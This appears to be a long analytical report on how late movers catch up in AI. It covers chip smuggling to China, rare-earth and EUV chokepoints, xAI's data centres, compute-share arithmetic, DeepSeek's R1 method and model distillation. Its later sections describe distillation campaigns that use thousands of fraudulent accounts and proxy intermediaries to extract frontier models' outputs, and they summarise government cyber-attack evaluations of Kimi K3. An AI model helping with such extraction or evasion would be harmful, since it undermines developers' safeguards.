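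Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had long denied that the company's best chips were reaching China this way. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he said he had learned in 2024 of a government investigation into Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore. Megaspeed later resisted Nvidia's attempts to look at some of its chips, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025.

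Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and that the Justice Department is also investigating. His testimony establishes that smuggling happens, which he had commercial reasons to deny, but gives little indication of its scale. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, a range so wide that the actual number is largely unknown.

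Mollman (2026) notes in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that lawmakers also worry that Chinese firms use restricted chips remotely, in data centres abroad. Whether the late mover brings in chips or uses them remotely, it gets computing power but not the ability to make more of it, and has to find new suppliers for each generation of chips.

### China's hold on rare earths

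The rare earths are 17 metals with similar chemical properties. Two of them, neodymium and praseodymium, go into the strongest permanent magnets, and small amounts of two others, dysprosium and terbium, let those magnets work at high temperatures. Electric cars, drones, missiles and industrial robots use these magnets, as do the motors that position the wafer in ASML's machines.

Rare earths are fairly common despite their name. China has about half of the world's known reserves, and Brazil, India, Australia, Vietnam and the United States also have large deposits. China's share rises at each stage of production. The International Energy Agency estimated that in 2024 China did about 60% of the mining of rare earths for magnets, 91% of the refining and 94% of the magnet-making.

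Rare earths are difficult to refine because the metals are so alike. A plant has to pass them through hundreds of tanks of acid and solvent, each separating them only slightly, and the process leaves toxic and sometimes radioactive waste. The United States led the industry until the 1980s, so the basic chemistry is no secret. Chinese firms took over by refining more cheaply and at a much larger scale, and they have since gained decades of practice. China also forbids the export of its refining and magnet-making technology.

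In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. By May its magnet exports were about three quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford had to close a car factory in Chicago for a week. On 9 October China announced much broader rules. Foreign companies would need Chinese permission to export goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value, and China would review uses in advanced chips case by case.

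Trump and Xi Jinping reached a truce three weeks later. China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The suspension did not cover China's April licensing system, although China later began to give some exporters broader licences.

Other countries' estimates of how long they will depend on China for rare earths are much shorter than the estimates for EUV. U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in October 2025 that China's leverage would last 12 to 24 months. MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, plans to open a large magnet factory in 2028. The European Union's goal for 2030 is to process 40% of the strategic raw materials it uses.

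Japan's experience suggests that these estimates are optimistic. China cut off its rare earths for about two months in 2010, during a dispute over a fishing boat. Japan then paid for new supplies, mainly by backing the Australian company Lynas, but more than a decade later it still got around 60% of its rare earths from China, down from about 90%. After the dispute, prices collapsed, and the main American producer went bankrupt in 2015. A dominant supplier can drive out competitors this way again at any time by selling cheaply. To protect MP Materials from this, the American government has guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years, set at nearly twice the Chinese price at the time.

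### Preserving a lead or paying for a substitute

Supporters of export controls think the controls preserve a lead. Reuters's sources inside the Chinese effort agree that the restrictions slowed it for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in 2024 that the ban on EUV exports would leave China 10 to 15 years behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*.

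ASML says of the MATCH Act that a blockade would speed up the development of Chinese equipment, according to 快科技's Chinese news report *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). The Dutch parliament has told Congress that the bill risks undermining the advantage it is meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Both could be right even though they have an obvious interest, since China still provides between a sixth and a fifth of ASML's sales.

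China already wanted to make its own chips before the export controls, and had set up a national chip fund in 2014, but the controls changed how Chinese chipmakers behave. SMIC would rather have a proven ASML machine than an unreliable Chinese one, so as long as it could buy from ASML, Chinese toolmakers had few customers to learn from. Once ASML can't deliver, SMIC has to buy the worse machine and help fix it. Controls therefore give the late mover's suppliers practice in a working factory, which money alone could hardly have bought.

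China's rare-earth controls had the same effect on its customers. Carmakers that had never cared where their magnets came from began looking for other suppliers, and governments began funding them. In this case, though, Japan and the United States could have had alternatives within a few years if they had kept funding them when prices fell.

Whether a control is worthwhile despite this drawback depends mostly on how long it takes to develop a substitute. The case for controlling EUV machines is strong, because China would have been trying to copy them anyway and probably won't succeed on a commercial scale before the mid-2030s. The case is less clear for immersion DUV machines, since China will have its own in volume in two to five years if UBS is right. TNW concludes that Europe will probably lose its strongest leverage over Chinese chipmaking long before China closes the gap in EUV.

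The same forecast could also be a reason to act now. Aishengna's plans would give China about 25 machines by the end of 2027, whereas it imported about 45 DUV machines a year between 2021 and 2024. A ban would hurt most while the replacements are few and unreliable, and a ban on repairs would also affect the machines China already has. This argument should persuade someone who expects the next three years to decide who leads in AI, but anyone who expects the competition to last 20 years should worry more about creating a second ASML.

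### When each side holds a chokepoint

China knows about ASML's machines but can't get equivalents in time, so directly copying the leader's strategy seems to fail here. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption may still hold, because it only requires an analogous strategy that gains about as much influence, and another chokepoint may provide one. In 2025 China could not make EUV machines, but it got the United States to suspend an export rule by threatening to withhold rare earths. This is a real example of why Davidson's leader would struggle to withdraw from trade, since a country can be far ahead in AI and still be unable to make its own motors.

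Factories hold small stocks of magnets, so a Chinese cut-off can stop production within weeks. An American ban on new lithography machines takes years to have its full effect because the old ones keep running, unless ASML also stops repairing them. China's threat is therefore better suited to a sudden confrontation, and the American one to a long competition.

Both threats also lose value with use, because each cutoff gives the other side a stronger reason to build a replacement. Threatening a cutoff is therefore often more useful than imposing one. But holding back won't preserve the leverage indefinitely, because both sides already know they are vulnerable. If the United States and its allies can make enough magnets by the early 2030s and China can't make EUV chips in volume until late in that decade, only the United States and its allies will have leverage for several years. A government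 that expects to lose its leverage may be tempted to use it while it still can.

The magnets could become more important before then. An owner needs chips to lead in AI software, but needs robots to turn that lead into a much larger economy, as in Davidson's scenario. Robots contain many motors that use these magnets, so China could slow the leader just when its output would otherwise start to multiply.

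This protects China much more than it protects late movers in general. Few countries control anything that the leader can't replace, and a private owner of an AI system controls neither ASML's exports nor China's magnets. The Netherlands does control a chokepoint, but the MATCH Act would let the United States overrule it after 150 days. Controlling part of a supply chain protects a smaller country only to the extent that it can resist pressure from the larger countries that depend on that supply.

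## xAI's data centres: buying chips, memory and power late

An AI company that controls no chokepoint can still buy from the firms that do. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, more than seven years after OpenAI began, and tried to catch up mainly by spending heavily on computing power. It has two large data centres, Colossus and Colossus 2, near Memphis, Tennessee. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and the AI business is now called SpaceXAI.

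xAI is a favourable test of whether a late entrant can catch up by spending, because no government was trying to keep chips from it and it had $12.7 billion to invest in 2025 alone. Poorer late movers would have little hope if xAI could not catch up. Even if it did, a company starting today might be unable to make the same purchases.

### A data centre in a few months

xAI took 122 days to bring its first cluster of chips at Colossus online, inside the shell of an existing factory, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a document the company filed before listing its shares in June 2026. It gives 91 days for the first cluster at Colossus 2. By SpaceX's benchmark, a 100-megawatt data centre on undeveloped land takes about two years.

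The 91-day figure depends on when the count starts. According to *Colossus 2* (2026), a profile by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, workers began clearing land in late February 2025, and the first cluster was probably running by 19 October, nearly eight months later. That is still about three times as fast as the benchmark, for a cluster more than twice the size.

The site then grew quickly. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the site's total cost and the power available to its computing equipment. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

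| Date | Power for computing | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 239 MW | $9.1 billion |
| April 2026 | 490 MW | $18.6 billion |
| June 2026 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
| Early 2027 (projected) | 1,531 MW | $58.0 billion |

xAI also seems to have built cheaply. An earlier draft of SpaceX's filing put the first two clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. But the table implies about $38 million per megawatt, so the lower figure evidently leaves out the chips. Most of the money went on hardware that xAI bought from Nvidia, as its competitors could.

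### Turbines on trailers

To get power quickly, xAI put gas turbines just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. Epoch AI suggests xAI may have expected faster approval there. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines would be exempt from air permits. The regulator considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months.

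The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026. Its complaint describes at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The NAACP estimates that the turbines could release roughly 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. In February 2026, Simon published aerial pictures as evidence that xAI was defying federal rules (*Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*). Residents have also proposed a class action over the noise, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*.

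The Justice Department has tried to stop the NAACP's case and filed a claim against the organisation for that purpose, according to *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026). The court refused one such attempt on 19 October. On 30 October, Judge Debra Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss the case and ruled that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources.

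Dierickx and Cool would expect such haste to cost extra. Part of the burden here fell on the people who live near the turbines. The NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted every turbine as one violation a day, a year of maximum penalties would cost xAI about $1.2 billion. Anthropic, a rival AI company, now pays SpaceX slightly more than that for one month of computing. A fine alone would therefore not make the shortcut unprofitable, but an order to switch off the turbines would do xAI much more harm.

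The shortcut may also work only for companies that took it early. A company that wants to use trailer-mounted turbines now knows that a federal judge has rejected the argument for running them without permits. xAI may eventually have to add pollution controls, but it has already used the electricity for a year.

### What the computing power bought

xAI released its first model, Grok-1, in November 2023. SpaceX reports that within two years Grok had reached the level of the best models on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions written by experts, and had done so faster than other companies. SpaceX chose that benchmark itself, and one test of scientific reasoning does not cover everything a model is for. Still, it suggests that a newcomer with enough money could get close to the leaders in about two years.

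xAI has found it harder to get ahead of its rivals. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and two of those companies rent chips from SpaceX. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for about 325,000 Nvidia chips at the two Colossus sites. In *SpaceX*, the newsletter writer robonomics quotes a similar contract under which Google pays $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips from October 2026. Together, Anthropic and Google rent about as many chips as Colossus 2 contained in June.

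These contracts are some evidence that xAI's main problem was no longer a shortage of computing power. If SpaceX could earn more by using the chips for Grok, it would have a reason to keep them. Anthropic apparently gets enough value from them to justify paying $15 billion a year. xAI had bought the hardware, but it may have lacked the research skill or the customers to make the best use of it.

SpaceX could answer that it is too early to judge. Colossus 2 reached its present size only in mid-2026, and SpaceX was still training Grok-5 there when it filed its document. SpaceX says it has enough capacity for both its own models and its tenants, and either side can end the Anthropic agreement with 90 days' notice. It also needs the money from its tenants. Its AI business took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including revenue from leasing computing power (Gerut, *SpaceX posts first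 operating profit as public company*, 2026), but invested $16.44 billion (EconoTimes, *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*, 2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI became leading AI developers without owning most of their chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes xAI, before SpaceX bought it, as the only major independent AI developer that owned most of the computing power it used. The others rented from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Renting works well as long as the owner is willing to keep supplying the chips, but a developer with a 90-day contract could lose its computing power just when the owner needs it for its own models.

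### Who holds the world's computing power

Colossus 2 makes xAI look further ahead than it is. In September 2026 it was the largest operating AI data centre by power, but by 6 November Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked it second, at an estimated 946 megawatts, behind a site at New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic, at an estimated 1,037 megawatts. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order could easily be wrong. In November Epoch AI still described Colossus 2 as the largest by computing capacity, presumably because its chips do more work per watt.

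The record for computing capacity at a single site changes hands often. Colossus took it from a Google site in September 2024 and lost it to New Carlisle in June 2025. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since Colossus opened.

A company can also own far more computing power than its largest building holds. Broadcom, which helps make Google's own AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is almost twice the roughly 1.1 million H100 equivalents that xAI had assembled at Colossus 2 in 16 months.

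Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, the latest date available for shares by owner, up from 63% at the start of 2024. It found that Google owned the most, and Morris's Financial Times article about the estimates, *Epoch AI*, puts Google's share at about 25%. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

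Shares by user are different. OpenAI used between 10% and 15% of the total at the end of 2025, mostly on rented chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest was used for other work, such as choosing advertisements, and a rich newcomer could try to outbid its users. Outbidding them may become harder within a few years, because Epoch AI expects the leading developers to use a much larger share.

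### Memory and packaging

A newcomer that wants new chips depends on three kinds of manufacturing. TSMC makes the processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips that supply the processor with data very quickly. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a step called *advanced packaging*.

In 2025 four chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor manufacturing, according to Epoch AI. They could get more processors by outbidding phone and computer makers for TSMC's existing capacity. But they already used nearly all the packaging and memory, so they had to wait for new production lines to get more.

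Packaging was the main shortage in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC responded by expanding its packaging capacity from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, and the shortage eased. This is a useful precedent for late movers, because packaging capacity that had seemed unavailable to newcomers became available again within about a year.

Memory then became the problem. In May, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reported that all three suppliers had effectively sold out and that the shortage would probably last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the ASML machines. They would presumably want first claim on the output, so a newcomer could find that even the capacity of unbuilt factories is already reserved.

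The memory shortage has spread beyond AI. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, 2026). A newcomer would have to bid against phone and computer makers for the other half, and factories that make ordinary memory can't quickly switch to high-bandwidth memory.

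Nvidia has $145 billion of supply commitments, according to TechRadar's *Our ability to achieve orbital AI at scale*. These are a serious obstacle for a company that wants to design its own chips and needs memory and packaging for them. But they help Nvidia make chips for AI developers that are happy to buy from it, and those developers have to persuade Nvidia to sell to them ahead of other customers.

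### Anthropic's $895 billion

AI developers are making large commitments too. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). By comparison, it spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion a year, and its spending is growing about fourfold annually, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

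At the current rate, $895 billion would last more than 22 years. If spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would last only about two and a half:

$40 billion × (4²·⁵ − 1) / ln 4 ≈ $895 billion.

So the commitments, which would be enormous for a company that stayed the same size, are quite modest for one that expects its recent growth to continue.

These commitments don't necessarily shut newcomers out. A supplier with a signed contract can borrow money to expand, and may end up building more than its first customer needs. Anthropic also takes on a risk that a newcomer avoids. If demand for its models grows more slowly than it hopes, it may have to pay for computing power it can't use, and competitors might be able to rent the surplus cheaply. The commitments hurt newcomers most in the next few years, when suppliers can reserve output under them but can't yet expand production.

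### Power, turbines and land

A newcomer with chips also needs electricity to run them. According to SpaceX, American electricity generation grew by only 0.1% a year from 2008 to 2023 and by less than 3% a year from 2023 to 2025, while China's grew about twice as fast in the later period. SpaceX has a reason to stress this, since it wants investors to back data centres in orbit, but slow growth does make it harder for a grid operator to connect a customer that uses as much power as a city.

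Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 data-centre projects announced since 2021 that would each need over 100 megawatts. Together they would need more than 35 gigawatts, about 70 times the capacity the NAACP attributes to the Southaven turbines. Companies may never build some of them, but every serious project needs a grid connection, its own generators or both.

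Only one company can hold a given place in the queue for a grid connection or a given delivery slot from a turbine maker. Others have to wait or pay that company to give it up. The largest projects plan to generate their own power, so they avoid the wait for the grid but have to compete for turbines. xAI was able to do this when fewer companies were trying it on such a scale. A newcomer could also buy a company that already has a place in the queue, or look for a country with power to spare.

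Land is easier to find. Microsoft is building in Wisconsin, OpenAI has sites in Texas and New Mexico, and Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. These places have little in common except space and a way to get electricity, so no single site resembles the gorge in the earlier example. A factory shell beside a strong power line is rarer than an empty field, but it mainly saves time. Local consent may be harder to get, because residents who have read about Southaven will probably ask more questions of the next company, even one that plans to follow the rules.

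### Why the next order matters more than the chips

Suppose an owner has 20% of the world's AI computing power and stops buying. Its chips keep running, but everyone else keeps adding more. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total stock grows at the same rate, the owner's share after one year is

20% / 2.5 = 8%.

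Sales and the stock could grow at different rates, because sales add to the stock. But if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock's growth rate approaches that rate. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which would leave the owner with 7.7%.

The same arithmetic shows how quickly a newcomer can catch up. Let s be an owner's starting share and f the fraction of all new chips that it buys. If the stock starts at 1, it reaches 2.5ᵗ after t years, of which 2.5ᵗ − 1 is new. The owner's share is then

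(s + f × (2.5ᵗ − 1)) / 2.5ᵗ.

The table compares the owner who stops buying with a newcomer who starts with nothing and buys 20% of all new chips.

| Years from now | Owner who stops buying | Newcomer who buys 20% of new chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 12% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 16.8% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 18.7% |

The newcomer passes the old owner after about nine months. The old chips lose share even faster in running AI agents, because newer chips are particularly good at it. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in a year, which would cut the share of an owner who added none from 20% to 4.3%.

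xAI could assemble so much computing power so soon after its founding because most of the world's AI chips are always fairly new, so an owner who missed the earlier ones hasn't missed much. But the newcomer in the table has to buy a fifth of the chips the industry makes every year, so the lasting asset is the ability to keep buying.

The largest owners seem to have that ability. The five companies' share of the world's computing power rose from 63% to 71% in less than two years, so they must have acquired more than 71% of what the industry added in that time. Their existing chips became less important as quickly as anyone else's, but they replaced them with an even larger share of the new ones. An owner with a large stock can also rent out this year's chips to help pay for next year's, as in the hardware loop of Sytsma's model.

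SpaceX's position is less secure than its data centres suggest. According to TechRadar, it buys chips order by order and has no long-term contracts with suppliers. It hopes to depend less on them through Terafab, a chip-making project with Tesla and Intel, but the partners had not agreed on any specific factory when SpaceX filed its document. Until they build one, Nvidia could reduce SpaceX's share more by selling its chips to someone else for a year than a competitor could by copying Colossus.

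Late movers also benefit from the industry's fast growth, which may not last. Sales growth has already slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023. If the world's stock grew by only 25% a year, an owner who stopped buying would still have 16% of it after one year, and the newcomer would need about three years to catch up instead of nine months. A company that plans to enter late would do better to buy before most of the chips it will compete against have been made.

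## DeepSeek and the copying of AI models

xAI tried to catch up by buying as many chips as it could. The Chinese company DeepSeek had far fewer, and had to use them well. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, only four months later. R1 came close to o1 on several benchmarks. It was also an *open-weight* model, meaning that anyone could download its trained parameters and run it.

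### How DeepSeek followed o1

OpenAI said that it had trained o1 with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. It also said that o1 did better when it spent longer on a problem. It kept the details secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users.

The release of o1 still gave competitors useful information. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, explain that researchers had long suspected that more thinking time would help, but didn't know whether the approach would work at scale. Once o1 showed that it did, OpenAI's competitors shifted their efforts to a goal they knew was achievable. The bombing of Hiroshima had similarly removed Soviet doubts about whether an atomic bomb would work.

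DeepSeek still had to find a method. It began with V3, an ordinary language model that it had released in December 2024. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes what it did next:

1. The model writes 16 answers to a question that has a checkable solution, such as a mathematics problem.
2. A program rewards each answer for being correct and for setting out its reasoning in the required format.
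3. The program compares each answer's reward rᵢ with the rewards of the whole group: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with a positive Aᵢ more likely and answers with a negative Aᵢ less likely.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 answers are correct. Each correct answer then scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so a rare success has a large effect on the model.

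During this training, the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, although nobody had given it worked solutions to imitate. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added stages of training, starting with a few thousand readable examples, to produce R1. DeepSeek then published the method along with the parameters.

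### What the $5.6 million left out

Many news reports said that R1 had cost less than $6 million. The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and describes V3. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export controls. The training took 2.788 million chip-hours, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5.576 million.

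The $6 million figure leaves out the extra training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000. More importantly, it leaves out salaries, earlier research and failed experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI laboratories spend most of their computing budgets on experiments. A newcomer with $6 million therefore could not have repeated what DeepSeek did.

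The training was still very efficient. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 11 times as many chip-hours, on better chips, and performed no better. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computation as o1, although its figure for o1 is largely a guess.

### How AI knowledge spreads

Some knowledge spreads because its owner publishes it. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Companies that release open-weight models share even more, because others can modify the finished product. DeepSeek built some smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had made R1.

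Skilled researchers can come close to reproducing an AI model from a few public clues. A small academic team did this with AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, but this doesn't consistently favour late movers. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs, so they can hire other companies' best people.

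Stealing a model's parameters could be the fastest way to copy it. Arbel and Tokson think AI companies' defences are often too weak to keep out government hackers. They know of at least one breach in which someone stole a major AI company's data, and suspect that others have gone unnoticed.

A late mover can also learn a great deal without stealing the parameters, simply by using the leader's model.

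### What distillation can transfer

*Distillation* means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A company sends the teacher many questions, collects its answers, and trains the student to produce similar ones. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

DeepSeek used R1 to train several smaller models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The table gives their scores on AIME, an easier set of mathematics problems called MATH, and the GPQA Diamond science questions. Active parameters are the ones a model uses at each step.

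| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The small student model kept 86% of its teacher's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME, which is harder. A company that looked only at MATH would think that distillation had transferred nearly all of the teacher's ability.

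Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, are enough to distil R1. V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 3,700 times as many, before it became R1. Distillation needs so little text partly because the model being trained has already learned a language and many facts, and mainly has to learn how to use them.

Distilled models tend to be worse at recalling facts, and may do well on popular benchmarks but less well on other work. Distillation also doesn't give a laboratory the chips, software and practice problems it needs for its own reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation makes a late mover's computing power several times as effective, but not ten times. If the multiple is four, a late mover with a tenth of the leader's computing power can do as much as it could with 40% without distillation.

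### Accusations and replies

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors to use their models this way. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with the company's model Claude. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, no more than a busy customer might have. In June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of an even larger campaign, and in September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

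The American government supports these accusations. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese companies. The agencies say that distillation is central to these companies' strategy, and that DeepSeek used it to train V3 and R1.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek acknowledges that web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not include them on purpose. Either these pages or deliberate distillation could explain why V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT. Tian Feng, a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said that distillation is common in the industry and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026).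 Alibaba had not commented when that article appeared.

Anthropic's claim that large-scale distillation took place is credible because the company can count suspicious accounts and exchanges directly. It is harder to tell how much the distillation helped, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure this. R1's published training method rewards correct answers and doesn't need a teacher model. DeepSeek may have had help from OpenAI's outputs, but it also used a method that OpenAI had not explained.

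### Trying to stop it

A laboratory can block suspicious accounts, but the American agencies say that Chinese companies spread their requests over many providers and hide the requests' origin through a grey market of go-betweens. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, writes that a company can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to prevent because the original user may be a genuine customer. The Chinese government has warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to hold back Chinese models.

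Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that distillation could also weaken America's chip controls, because it lets Chinese companies benefit from training that they lack the chips to do themselves. The United States has therefore been restricting both distillation and access to chips. Tighter safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic and new American rules on overseas data centres are delaying Chinese models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

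These delays suggest that late movers depend on American technology. But the two restrictions tightened at about the same time, so it's unclear how much of the delay came from losing distillation and how much from losing chips.

### How many months behind

One way to measure a late mover's lag is to find when the leaders first had a model about as good as its best one. Epoch AI does this for open-weight models with an index that combines many benchmarks. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, was released on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. That is above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18 November 2025 (153.5), so K2.6 was at least five months behind when it came out.

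Epoch AI's main estimate allows for uncertainty in the scores. Epoch recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher at least 5% of the time. The average lag in early 2026 was four months by this rule, and six months by the stricter rule that the open-weight model must have the higher score.

Other groups have made similar measurements, including CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's measurements are in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The table also includes two findings listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

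| Who measured it, and when | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models | about 8 months |
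| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Open-weight and closed models at hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models at hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models at visual reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models at hacking | 6 to 7 months |

A lag of four to eight months fits most of the recent evidence, but there is no clear trend. The general lag between open-weight and closed models grew by a month, while AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank. Epoch AI's later hacking result is at the high end of AISI's range, but it comes from a different set of tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks the gap moves in cycles, growing when a leader makes a breakthrough and shrinking as others reproduce it.

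Whether a Chinese model appears to have caught up with American ones depends heavily on the test. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model beat the leading American models at designing the visible parts of websites, and the title of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reflected the excitement. Moonshot's own results were more modest, with K3 beating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 published benchmarks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

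Government testers then gave K3 harder tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, K3 never gained full control of a program in 41 attempts, whereas the best models succeeded in about 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. This is plausible, because the public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking and would give a copier fewer answers about hacking to learn from. But Moonshot may instead have trained K3 less on hacking.

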